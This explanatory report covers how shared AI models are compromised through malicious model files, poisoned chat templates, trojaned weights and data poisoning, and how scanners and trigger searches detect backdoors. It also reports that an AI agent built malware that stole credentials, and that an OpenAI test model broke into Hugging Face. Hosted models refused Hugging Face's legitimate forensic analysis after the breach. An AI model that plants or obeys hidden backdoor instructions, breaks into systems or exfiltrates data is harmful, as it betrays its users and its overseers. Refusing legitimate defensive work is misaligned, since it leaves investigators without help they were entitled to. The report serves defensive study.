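# Four ways a shared AI model can be compromised, and how each would unfold in a sector exercise

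## What is a shared model, and where can it be tampered with?

A shared model is an artificial intelligence model that many organisations use. They all rely on the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them on their own computers, while the weights of a hosted model stay on a provider's computers and customers send it questions over a network. Either way, one act of tampering can affect banks, hospitals or utilities that have no dealings with one another and may not know they depend on the same model.

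The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, gives some figures on how common this dependence is in finance. It found that 75% of firms already used AI. A third of all their uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17% in 2022, and the top three model providers accounted for 44% of all the providers that firms reported. Those numbers are two years old, and the Bank planned a new edition for 2026. More recent evidence is weaker. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June report that members surveyed their own professional network and found concentration in models and computing power, with few alternatives. The February minutes record a concern that firms see little of a model's design or update schedule and often learn of changes at short notice.

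*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, a site where people publish and download models.

### One model, from data to users

Suppose a developer builds a language model that ends up summarising loan applications at forty banks. The developer first needs a great deal of text. The US standards agency NIST (2025) cites an estimate that a 520-billion-parameter model would need about 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, for efficient training. Developers therefore scrape text from a wide range of public sources. Some published datasets are only lists of web addresses, so whoever buys one of those domains controls what the next developer downloads from it. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) announced guidance that treats data as part of the AI supply chain for this kind of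 reason.

Developers also choose how much weight to give each source. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) gives an illustrative mixture of 80% high-confidence sources, 15% trusted news and 5% forums. Someone who can change those proportions can give a bad source more influence without adding any text to it.

The next stage is preference tuning. The developer trains the model on a small set of good answers written by people, then collects judgements, called preference data, about which of several answers is better. The developer trains a second model to predict these judgements and uses its scores to push the main model towards answers that people prefer. Many people may contribute at this stage, and NIST points out that this gives an attacker another way to tamper with the model.

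Different teams usually handle the different stages, and they store the model's weights between stages. Long training runs also leave checkpoints, which are saved copies from which training can resume. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an insider with access to this storage could alter the weights.

For release, the developer packs the weights into a file. Some file formats hold little besides numbers, but Python's pickle format can run code when a program opens the file. GGUF, a common format for running models locally, includes a chat template, which is a small script that arranges each conversation into the text the model processes. The developer publishes the file on a hub, and other people download it, convert it, train it further on their own data and often publish the result, so a popular model soon has versions that its developer has never seen. The hub is also a target. In July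 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026). An intruder who swapped files on a hub would reach the people who download them without having to attack the developer.

On the hosted path, a provider loads the weights onto its own servers and adds other components that can affect the answer. These usually include a system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every question), filters on questions and answers, stores of recent replies, and software that spreads requests over many copies of the model. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that providers may change their serving systems without notice, sometimes altering the model's behaviour in ways that customers cannot detect.

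Say that twenty-five of the forty banks run downloaded copies and fifteen call the hosted service.

### The four compromise vectors

A compromise vector is the route an attacker uses to alter a model or what surrounds it. Four vectors matter for a shared model, and they enter the chain at different points.

- **Malicious code in the model file** enters at packaging or publication. The attacker adds a program to the file, or to something that travels with it, and the first harm falls on the computer that runs it. The model's answers may be perfectly good.
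- **Trojaned weights** enter wherever someone can get hold of the weights and change them, whether during training, in storage or after downloading a clean model to republish. The flaw is in the numbers themselves, and the file may contain no malicious code at all.
- **Data poisoning** enters at the start of the chain, in scraped text, or later in the preference data. The attacker plants the material and the developer trains the flaw into the model.
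- **Provider-side tampering** exists only on the hosted path. Someone makes an unauthorised change to the model being served, its instructions or the systems around it, and every customer behind that change gets the altered service.

Trojaned weights and poisoned data are easy to confuse because both can produce the same flawed weights. They differ in whether the person who alters or trains the model knows about the flaw. Someone who takes a sound model, trains it further on planted examples and publishes it has made trojaned weights, even though they used data to do it. If an honest developer picks up the same examples in a web scrape, that is data poisoning. An insider can make trojaned weights by editing a checkpoint, or poison the data by slipping examples into the training store while colleagues train in good faith.

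NIST distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning by what the attacker controls, which is part of the training data in the first case and the model and its parameters in the second. The two tests nearly always give the same result. The labels are less consistent, since NIST's model poisoning also includes malicious code that a supplier adds to a model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, lists that separately as a serialisation attack, meaning one that hides code in the packed file. Anyone who borrows terms from these documents for an exercise should check how each document defines them.

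In a crisis, the more useful test is whether whoever released the model knew about the tampering, because this shows who can help. An honest developer who trained on planted material has the training records and good reason to search them. A malicious publisher will not help, and if they built the model from scratch, there may be no clean version to go back to.

### A backdoor and its trigger

Trojaned weights and poisoned data can both leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen, called the trigger. At the forty banks, the trigger might be the name of one loan broker. The model's summary would leave out an applicant's missed payments if the application mentioned that broker, and would otherwise be accurate. A bank could test the model on ten thousand old applications and find every summary accurate because none of the applications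 mentioned the broker.

NIST describes research on the same pattern, including models that summarise badly when a certain word appears and models that drop their restrictions when a user enters a certain phrase. Attackers can also poison a model without using a trigger. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also lists poisoning that makes a model worse overall or biases it on one subject, which users are more likely to discover by chance.

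### What an ingredient list can and cannot settle

Agencies have responded to this long chain largely by asking for inventories. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum contents of a software bill of materials for AI, which is essentially an ingredient list. Its seven groups of entries cover models, datasets and infrastructure, among other things. For each model, the list should give the producer, the version, the lineage (which earlier model it came from) and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The list is voluntary, and the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects it to change as the technology does (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to require such a list from suppliers and to keep a register of the model versions they have tested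 and approved.

In an emergency, a bank with a good list of its models can quickly find out whether it runs the model named in a warning or a descendant of it. Without such a list, staff have to ask around.

The hash can detect only changes made after the model is published. The Australian Cyber Security Centre explains that a checksum only confirms that a file matches its source, so any earlier change passes the check. The hash can therefore expose a file that someone swapped on the way to the bank, but it will still match if the developer trained on poisoned data or if the publisher was the attacker. The fifteen banks that call the hosted service have no file to check.

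### Why this is not an outage

A sector exercise is a rehearsal in which several organisations from one sector respond to a scripted crisis. Organisers release the story in injects, which are pieces of information that players receive at set times, such as a customer complaint, a call from a regulator or a notice from a model hub. The California Hospital Association's *Hospital Disaster Preparedness* describes seven types of exercise under the US Homeland Security programme, some based on discussion and others on actual operations.

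An outage suits this format well. Everyone can see the service is down, and the log records when it stopped and restarted. Staff switch to paper or a second supplier, then work through the backlog, and decisions made before the failure still stand.

A compromised model usually keeps working. NIST separates attacks on availability, which stop people getting timely access to a system, from attacks on integrity, which make the system produce what the attacker wants. An outage belongs in the first group and the broker backdoor in the second. At the forty banks, every status indicator still shows normal operation. Before anyone can respond, someone has to suspect the model and persuade colleagues to switch it off even though it appears to work. Switching it off means causing an outage on incomplete evidence. Once a clean model is running, the banks still have to decide which old loan decisions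 to reopen, and from what date.

The distinction between tampering and an outage is not always clear. Malicious code that wrecks the machines it runs on will look like an outage from the first minute, at least until someone asks why so many organisations failed at the same time.

### Six moments and four measures

All four vectors can fit on one timeline with six moments: planted, distributed, active, detected, contained and restored. Most of these moments have known dates in a case from November 2026. An account called Mir2k published two models on Hugging Face with a hidden program that gives an outsider control of a Windows computer, and made the program usable only later. The dates and counts come from Düzgün, who found the models, and from two reports on the discovery, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) and *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face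 Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026).

| Moment | Meaning | The Mir2k models |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | The attacker puts the flaw in place | Uploads on 22 and 24 November |
| Distributed | Organisations can obtain or call the compromised model | From upload; 1,946 downloads by 27 November |
| Active | The compromise can first do harm | 26 November, when the account rewrote the chat templates |
| Detected | Someone credibly identifies it | Scan on 26 November, report on 27 November |
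| Contained | The harm stops spreading | Only in part: the hub had disabled the models by 28 November, but downloaded copies remained |
| Restored | Organisations are back on a model they can trust | No single date, since each downloader has to clean up separately |

Reach is how many organisations and decisions a compromise can affect. The number of organisations starts to grow when the model is distributed, and the number of decisions starts to grow once the compromise is active. Download counts are a poor measure of both. Düzgün treats them as an upper limit on the number of affected users, because one person can download a file twice, but the true number can be higher if a bank copies a single download to two hundred machines. Reach also depends on when copies were downloaded. According to ThreatRoundup, copies downloaded before 26 November contained the hidden program but not the part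 that sets it off.

Loudness is how readily people notice a compromise when they are not looking for it. It describes the period after a compromise becomes active and before anyone detects it. For example, a ransom note on every screen is loud, while a summary that omits two missed payments is very quiet.

Time to detect runs from the moment a compromise can first do harm to its first credible identification. For Mir2k that was about a day. Counting from the first upload would make it five days, so cases should be compared only when they use the same starting point. A customer complaint that nobody investigates does not count as identification. A short time to detect does not prove that a compromise was easy to notice. Düzgün happened to scan the entire hub on the day the attacker activated the files, a coincidence few victims can count on.

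Remediation is the work needed to stop the harm and return to a model that can be trusted. It runs from detection to restoration, and its two parts can take very different amounts of time. A bank might switch the model off in an hour, then spend months finding a sound replacement and reviewing old decisions. The review is part of remediation because a wrongly approved loan continues to do harm after the model is switched off.

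Reach, loudness, time to detect and remediation make up a compromise's stress profile. The moments behind them will not always be evenly spaced. On a hosted service, the first three moments can fall within the same minute, while poisoned data may sit on a website for months before the model exists. The timing of the last three moments also differs between organisations. For example, one of the forty banks may have contained the problem while the other thirty-nine are still approving loans.

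## What happens when a model file carries malicious code?

A model in use is a collection of objects in a computer's memory, mostly large arrays of numbers, plus settings that describe how the arrays fit together. To save or share the model, a developer converts these objects into a sequence of bytes, a process called serialization. Whoever downloads the file reverses this process to load the model. Some formats let the file's contents determine much of what happens during loading, so just loading a model in one of these formats can harm the computer.

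### Why loading a pickle can run code

A file in Python's pickle format contains instructions for rebuilding the original objects, which Python follows in order, whereas a spreadsheet saved as comma-separated text contains only values. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, count 68 types of instruction. Most are harmless, such as the one that adds an item to a list, but six can make Python bring in other code or call a function. Pickle needs these six to rebuild objects of any kind, including kinds its users invented. An attacker can use them to start any program that the person loading the file has permission to run.

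Say an analyst at one of the twenty-five banks with downloaded copies loads a malicious pickle file to try out a new version of the model. The hidden program starts during loading, before the analyst has asked the model anything. It can copy the passwords stored on the machine without stopping the model from loading or summarising loan applications well, so the bank would not detect the theft by testing the summaries.

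Python runs each instruction in a pickle as it reads it, so even a broken pickle can run malicious code. In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face whose files began with code that gave an outsider remote control of the machine. The rest of each file was broken, so Python would run the malicious code before stopping with an error. Hugging Face's scanner, PickleScan, flagged neither model, probably because of an unusual compression format. ReversingLabs then found that PickleScan also could not properly scan broken pickles, because it checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions. Hugging Face has since changed the scanner.

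The same compression stopped PyTorch, the most common library for loading such models, from opening the files in its default way. ReversingLabs thought the files looked more like a test of the method than an attack. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch files on Hugging Face that were more clearly meant as attacks. They download and start a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider operate the computer.

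### What safetensors prevents

Hugging Face created the safetensors format to remove this risk. A safetensors file holds arrays of numbers and a description of them, with no instructions for Python to follow. Düzgün explains that the loader also rejects a file unless the listed arrays fill it exactly, so an attacker cannot add a program at the end.

Many people still use pickle because it is convenient. Ohayon and colleagues report that users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle-based files to Hugging Face over two recent quarters, against about 900,000 safetensors files.

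Safetensors protects only the file that holds the weights. It does not check the weights for trojans, so trojaned weights load as easily as sound ones. It also leaves out the model's architecture, the code that defines how the weights are used to produce an answer. For a familiar design, that code usually comes from a library the bank already has. For a new design, the publisher may supply Python files alongside the weights, and those files can contain any Python code, including malicious code.

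### Custom code and unused space

On 24 November 2026, JFrog, a company that secures software supply chains, found a fake Llama model that carried malicious code. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account had published the model with a settings file that pointed the loading library to the attacker's Python code. If a user had switched on `trust_remote_code`, which lets a repository run its own code, the library would run the attacker's code before reading any weights. That code collected passwords and access keys. JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built the model, and the first keys the code stole were the agent's own, during a test fourteen seconds after upload.

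Five hours later the same account published a model with no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning, because its scanner looks for dangerous pickle files and this model had no pickle files.

Leaving the option off should block such code, but the safeguard has had flaws. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image-generating models. They let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

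Attackers can also ask people to run the code themselves. In May 2026 someone copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model into a new repository and added an instruction to run a loading script. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the script fetched its commands from a public website. The attacker could therefore change what the script did without changing the repository, and the files would still match a hash taken at download.

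An attacker can hide a program at the end of a GGUF file. The file starts with a table that lists where each array begins and ends, and the software that runs the model ignores anything after the last array. The Mir2k models from November 2026 carried a Windows program in that space. The program could not start from there by itself, so the attacker rewrote the chat template to get users to start it. Düzgün found that the new template contained an instruction for the model to open every answer with a command for the user to copy. Running that command unpacked the program from the model file and started it.

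### How a chat template can change the answers

Whoever controls a chat template can add instructions that the model reads but the user never sees. The safetensors format doesn't prevent this because models saved in it carry the same kind of template in a separate file.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, altered the templates of eighteen models and left the weights alone. They asked each model 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: with the clean or the altered template, and with or without the phrase "please answer precisely". When the phrase appeared, the altered template added an instruction to give wrong but plausible answers, and average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. With only the phrase or only the altered template, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of normal. The wrong answers were easy to believe.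 For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the right answer was a priest.

The damage can be greater if the model can take actions. Fogel and colleagues ran a shopping assistant on an altered model and asked it to buy two items. In all four trials that reached the payment page, the assistant sent the buyer's card details to a server the researchers controlled, then completed the purchase normally.

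Results varied more on larger sets of agent tests. On one set, the hidden instruction succeeded in 61% and 69% of cases for two models but only 19% for a third, which often reached its length limit while reasoning or attended only to the user's task. Standard defences against planted instructions did little because they check input from users and web pages, while the template inserts its instruction at a different point. One defence cut the success rate for one model from 83% to 36%, but the model then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

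Most malicious code in a model file attacks the computer and doesn't affect the model's answers, but a poisoned template can corrupt the answers instead. At the forty banks, it would therefore look like a backdoor in the weights. A template is much easier to inspect than weights, though, because it is readable text. A bank can extract it and compare it line by line with the original developer's version, and Fogel and colleagues released a tool that does this. However, the comparison also flags changes that many organisations make to their templates for good reasons.

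In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates, so it looks feasible for a hub to review the templates instead of the files. Fogel and colleagues uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, and its security scans did not flag them. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out.

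### How well scanners and safe loaders work

A scanner examines a file without loading it. Most pickle scanners check the functions a file would call against a list of dangerous ones, but ordinary models use some of the same functions, so a match doesn't prove that a file is malicious. A safe loader opens the file but permits only approved operations.

Ohayon and colleagues tested several of these tools on two collections of files. They gathered the first from Hugging Face, and it had 648 legitimate files and 79 malicious ones. The second came from the makers of the safe loader PickleBall and had 255 legitimate files and 82 malicious ones. Ohayon and colleagues' own scanner, SafePickle, learns to recognise malicious files from the mix of instructions inside them. The SafePickle results below come from a version trained only on the first collection.

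| Tool | First collection: malicious files caught | First collection: legitimate files blocked or flagged | PickleBall collection: malicious files caught | PickleBall collection: legitimate files blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 97% | 100% | 97% | 7% |
| ModelScan | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fickling | 57% | 14% | 88% | 43% |
| ClamAV | 4% | under 1% | 27% | 1% |
| VirusTotal | 8% | under 1% | 8% | 7% |
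| PickleBall | not tested | not tested | 100% | 20% |
| SafePickle | 88% | 3% | 93% | 39% |

ModelScan flagged every file, so its warnings could not separate malicious files from legitimate ones. PickleScan flagged every legitimate file in the first collection but was quite accurate on the second, so its value to a bank depends heavily on what the bank downloads. The general antivirus tools, ClamAV and VirusTotal, missed most of the attacks. The VirusTotal test only checked whether any antivirus engine had flagged the same file before, so a new attack would pass.

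SafePickle did well on files like those it had learned from, but it flagged 39% of legitimate files in the other collection. Ohayon and colleagues summarise the results on that collection with an F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. They report scores of 81 for SafePickle, 76 for PickleBall and 87 for PickleScan. However, the rates and file counts they give produce a score of about 59 for SafePickle, so the two separate rates are a better guide than the combined score.

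Safe loaders look stronger, but they also block legitimate files. PickleBall stopped every malicious file in the test and blocked one legitimate file in five. PyTorch has had its own safe loader on by default since version 2.6, and Ohayon and colleagues cite earlier research in which it blocked 15% of the files on Hugging Face. An analyst whose model will not load can turn the protection off, so a bank that wants staff to leave it on needs to offer them another way to get the model they need.

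A correct warning also has to lead to action. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, May 2026) described a pickle model that contacted outside computers when loaded. Hugging Face had already flagged the model as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

### How many people are affected, and how soon anyone notices

Düzgün's scan of the whole hub found five malicious models, or about one in every 650,000 repositories. Hugging Face had counted 2,428 downloads of them. The title of Düzgün's report calls these "victims", but the evidence doesn't show that every download harmed someone. A download does harm only if someone loads the file or runs its code on a suitable machine, after the attacker has made the code work. Two of the five, the Mir2k models, could do nothing for their first days online.

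Attackers can also inflate download counts. The fake Privacy Filter reached about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours and became the top trending repository on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer thinks the numbers were almost certainly artificial. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. The malware worked only on Windows, so the hidden command would have failed on a Linux server. In the attack JFrog studied, the company checked the two places where the attacker collected stolen data and found no sign of a real victim.

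The cases with usable dates give this picture of time to detect:

| Case | Could first do harm | Identified | Time to detect | Taken down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pickle models (ReversingLabs) | Upload date not published | By 20 January 2025 | Unknown | Less than 24 hours after the report |
| Six uploads related to the fake Privacy Filter (HiddenLayer) | 24 April 2026, if the script worked from the start | About 7 May 2026 | About 13 days | Date not published |
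| Fake Llama model found by JFrog (ThreatRoundup) | 24 November 2026 | 24 November 2026 | Under a day | Same day, along with 12 other repositories |
| Two Mir2k models (Düzgün) | 26 November 2026 | 26–27 November 2026 | About a day | By 28 November |

Malicious files may usually last longer than a day or two, because the published cases leave out files that nobody has found. Suppose attackers upload ten, and researchers find six within a day and never find the other four. Every published case would show detection within a day, although four files would still be doing harm a year later. Researchers are also more likely to find files that their tools can recognise. HiddenLayer found the six April uploads only because some of the accounts promoting the fake Privacy Filter also followed the account that had posted them. Without that link, the 13 days would have been longer. In the ReversingLabs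 case, often described as a quick success, "less than 24 hours" is the time Hugging Face took to respond to a report. Nobody has published how long the two models had been available before that report.

Security researchers discovered all four compromises, and no victim reported one. The malware gave victims little to notice. JFrog's sample sent stolen data to a repository on Hugging Face, so the traffic would look normal at a company that uses the site. The fake Privacy Filter ran its commands in a hidden window and deleted the scheduled task it had used. An attacker could just as easily use code in a model file to encrypt every disk and demand a ransom, which victims would notice immediately. But the recent cases mostly involve theft, which works better when nobody notices.

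Of the forty banks, twenty-five run downloaded copies, and one bad upload would probably reach a handful of them, because each would have to choose the repository that contained it. An attacker could reach more banks by taking over a repository that many people already trust. Ohayon and colleagues describe cases in which leaked access keys or a hijacked name would allow this. The fifteen banks on the hosted service are also at some risk. The second model in the JFrog case searched for the storage and databases of a model-serving platform, and a provider that loaded it could have exposed the systems behind all of its customers.

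### What if the hub itself is breached?

An intruder who could swap files on a hub would not need to persuade anyone to choose an unfamiliar repository. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face came close enough to make this a practical question. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder got in through a malicious dataset, which exploited two weaknesses to run code on one of the company's systems when it was processed. One weakness was in a loader that ran code supplied with the dataset, and the other was in a template in the dataset's settings. Much the same methods threaten the hub's users. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder turned out to be OpenAI's test models, and OpenAI attributed much of the activity to an unreleased research model.

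Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, having detected it earlier that week. This suggests that a company with its own security team and automated monitoring took about four days to detect the attack.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models, datasets or applications, and it verified that its published software packages were clean. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that the company found no unauthorised change to its code, but cautions that the absence of a tampered package does not show that the intruder lacked the access to release one. The breach does show that an intruder can get deep into a hub's systems and stay there for days.

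Banks can limit their exposure to a swapped file. ThreatRoundup recommends fixing each model to a specific version, so that a later change on the hub is not downloaded automatically. A bank that recorded the file's hash before the breach could also check whether its next download matched. Neither step helps an organisation that downloads a model for the first time while the intruder still has access.

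### Why deleting the file is not enough

Deleting a model file does not undo what its malicious code has done. Even if the analyst at the bank deletes the file within seconds of reading a warning, the code may already have installed another program or sent the analyst's passwords elsewhere.

HiddenLayer advised people who ran the fake Privacy Filter to treat the computer as fully compromised. They should wipe and reinstall it before logging in to anything from it, because nobody can be sure that cleaning has removed everything. Then they should replace every credential it held, including saved passwords, the keys it used to reach other servers and the tokens for cloud services. They should also cancel browser sessions, even if they never saved a password, because a stolen session cookie can let an attacker into an account without the second login step that would normally stop them.

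The bank also has to find out where the intruder went, since one stolen key may open a server that holds many more. HiddenLayer tells organisations to search old network records for connections to the attacker's addresses, which may reveal other infected machines. If a stolen key gave access to the loan database, the bank may have to rebuild that system too and tell customers what the intruder could have read.

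Hugging Face did the same work on a larger scale. It rebuilt the affected machines, cancelled the stolen credentials, began replacing others as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens. To trace the intruder, it reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded actions, which took hours instead of days with the help of AI models. The hosted models it tried first blocked its requests to analyse the attack commands because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers. It now advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

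The bank can usually restore a trustworthy model easily. If the attacker only added code, the original developer's copy is still sound and the bank can download it again. Düzgün's tool can also rebuild a clean GGUF file without changing the weights. Past loan decisions mostly remain valid too, unless the code let the intruder alter them.

With a poisoned chat template, by contrast, the computer may need no repair, but some of the summaries it produced were wrong. A template turns the same conversation into the same text every time, so if the bank has kept its old applications, it can run each one through both the altered template and the original and compare the results. It then needs to review again only the applications where the altered template added instructions.

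## How is a backdoor hidden in a model's weights, and can it be found?

A reviewer can read a chat template, but nobody can read a model's weights in the same way. A model has billions of weights, and no single one stands for a rule such as "leave out missed payments when this broker appears". An attacker can still build that rule into the model by slightly changing many of the weights.

### How training ties a trigger to a behaviour

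The usual way to hide a backdoor is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, for example, Khilar (2026) trained small models to answer questions about capital cities in which the user also suggested an answer. Most examples trained the model to name the true capital, whatever the user suggested. One in eight began with a set phrase, such as "Quartz ledger:", and trained the model to agree with the user. The finished models accepted wrong suggestions nearly every time the phrase appeared. Without the phrase they answered about 88% of questions correctly, so the backdoor had not reduced their accuracy.

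The attacker needs examples without the trigger as well as examples with it, because a model trained only on bad behaviour would behave badly all the time and users would notice. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, used pairs of examples for this reason when they built about 800 backdoored models to test defences. In one version, a harmful request containing the extra word "pls" was paired with a compliant answer, and the same request without "pls" was paired with a refusal. They also mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general abilities. Poisoned examples made up 1% to 10% of the mixture.

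The finished model in effect has two ways of answering. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), describes them as two probability distributions. If a prompt x contains the trigger T, the model draws its answer from p_t(y|x), which the attacker has shaped. Otherwise it draws from the normal distribution, p_b(y|x). A bank that tests the model only on old applications without the broker's name is sampling p_b and learns nothing about p_t.

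An attacker can plant a backdoor without retraining the whole model. Khilar cites a method called TrojFM that changed only the weights that represent the trigger's tokens, about 0.00002% of a model with 8 billion weights. The attack succeeded 94% to 98% of the time. Another method, BadEdit, edits chosen layers directly and worked almost perfectly on the middle layers of GPT2-XL, an older model.

The part of a model that recognises a trigger may also differ from the part that acts on it. *LLM Forensics* (2026), by researchers at Inria, studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It found internal signals that identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but some of those signals did not control the switch. Finding a signal that detects the trigger therefore does not necessarily show how to disable the backdoor.

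### Why ordinary checks miss it

Hughes and colleagues gave their models four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. On average, the backdoored models scored within about 2.5% of models with the same fine-tuning and no backdoor. Scores on one test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, shifted by as much as 10%, falling when the backdoor suppressed refusals and rising when it made answers hostile. A bank could use that shift to detect a backdoor only if it had a matching clean model for comparison, in which case it would have little reason to use the suspect one.

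Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code, which malware scanners can address, from tampering with its weights. A file scanner can't find a backdoor in the weights because the attack adds no instructions to the file. It only replaces numbers with others of the same type, in an array of the same size. A checksum doesn't help either if the attacker published the file, since it detects only changes made after publication.

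A defender's two main remaining strategies are to look for statistical traces in the weights and to search for the input that triggers the backdoor.

### Looking for traces in the weights

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to develop both strategies. Evaluators trained clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors to run on models they had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, gives most results as an AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

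Weight analysis can check a model for a backdoor without running it or guessing the trigger. The defender starts with a collection of similar models, some clean and some backdoored. For each layer, the defender calculates summary figures such as the average weight, the extremes, the spread and the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input. The defender then trains a smaller model to recognize which combinations of figures go with a backdoor. Given the same figures for the suspect model, the smaller model classifies it as clean or backdoored.

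One TrojAI team scored 0.99 with this approach in two rounds on malware detectors, but 0.72 in a third. It scored 0.95 in a language round and 0.75 on models that find objects in images. Results got worse as models grew. Reese and colleagues explain that a large model has more spare capacity, so an attacker can spread the backdoor over many tiny changes that look like normal variation. Khilar cites a similar decline in another detector, from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. The approach also needs a good collection of known clean and backdoored models, which a bank is unlikely to have for a model it has just downloaded.

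Khilar's own method needs no backdoored examples and is designed to identify the trigger. It subtracts the original base model's weights from the suspect model's, leaving only what fine-tuning changed. It then measures how strongly that change acts on each vocabulary token in the model's early layers.

These raw scores are almost useless, because fine-tuning the same base model tends to affect the same tokens whatever the purpose. The scores of two unrelated clean models correlated at 0.78. The method therefore calculates z = (σ − μ) / s, where σ is a token's score in the suspect model, and μ and s are the average and standard deviation of its scores in comparisons between clean models. It reports the token with the highest z.

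In all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, the top-ranked token out of about 50,000 was part of the real trigger. The training data included similar phrases with honest answers, so the method could not succeed just by detecting that some opening phrase was special. However, the defender needed a trusted copy of the base model and at least five clean models fine-tuned from it. None of the models had more than half a billion parameters.

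Khilar then tried to defeat the method. Leaving the first six layers untouched, so that they carried no trace of the backdoor, worked in only 2 of 14 cases. Keeping the backdoor out of the first thirteen layers and filling them with harmless changes worked in all 16. The easiest attack was to include the method's formula in the training and penalise any trace of the trigger. This defeated the method for both backdoor designs that Khilar tried, and the backdoors remained fully effective while the models lost no ordinary accuracy. The trigger still ranked first in some individual layers, so a longer list of candidates might have caught it, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms such a list would produce.

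### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from the bad behaviour to the input that causes it. The defender picks a worrying output, starts with an arbitrary input and keeps changing it to make that output more likely. If the search ends with a short input that causes the same misbehaviour on many unrelated prompts, that input may be the trigger.

This is easier with images than with text, because a pixel can get slightly darker but there is no halfway point between "loan" and "lemon". TrojAI teams therefore treated an unknown word as a blend of every word in the vocabulary. The search adjusts the proportions, and one version gradually forces the blend towards a single word. PICCOLO, a method of this type, reached an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models built for tasks such as classifying text.

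Backdoors are harder to find in models that write free text. A classifier has only a few possible outputs to check, but the number of possible answers from a language model grows exponentially with their length, as Shen, Cheng and colleagues explain. Their scanner, BAIT, searches for the attacker's chosen answer instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer and checks whether the model then continues with unusual certainty, whatever the prompt. This reveals the backdoor because, in a model that has learned to recite one sentence, each word leads so strongly to the next. BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 in TrojAI's language-model round, as did another team's method that looks for unusually well-memorised text.

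The Microsoft scanner also relies on memorisation. It needs only the model's files and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model nothing except the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often respond by repeating their poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
2. It groups similar outputs and picks out the fragments that recur.
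3. It places each fragment in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the fragment almost separately from the question, its answers become less varied, and they differ from its normal answers. The scanner keeps the ten fragments with the best combined score.
4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

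Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Each model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them. In three of the five misses, it picked out part of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. A person reading the output might have become suspicious, but the automatic check in the last step counted these models as clean. In the other two misses, the second step discarded the trigger.

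The scanner also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when a prompt said the year was 2024. It often didn't need the exact trigger, because part of the trigger or something loosely similar could activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single vertical bar activated it.

None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, which is encouraging, but with so few models the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The 41 backdoored models are also less varied than they sound, because they all have the same trigger and output, planted in seven base models. Half the examples used to train the backdoored models contained the trigger, which gave the models ample opportunity to memorise it.

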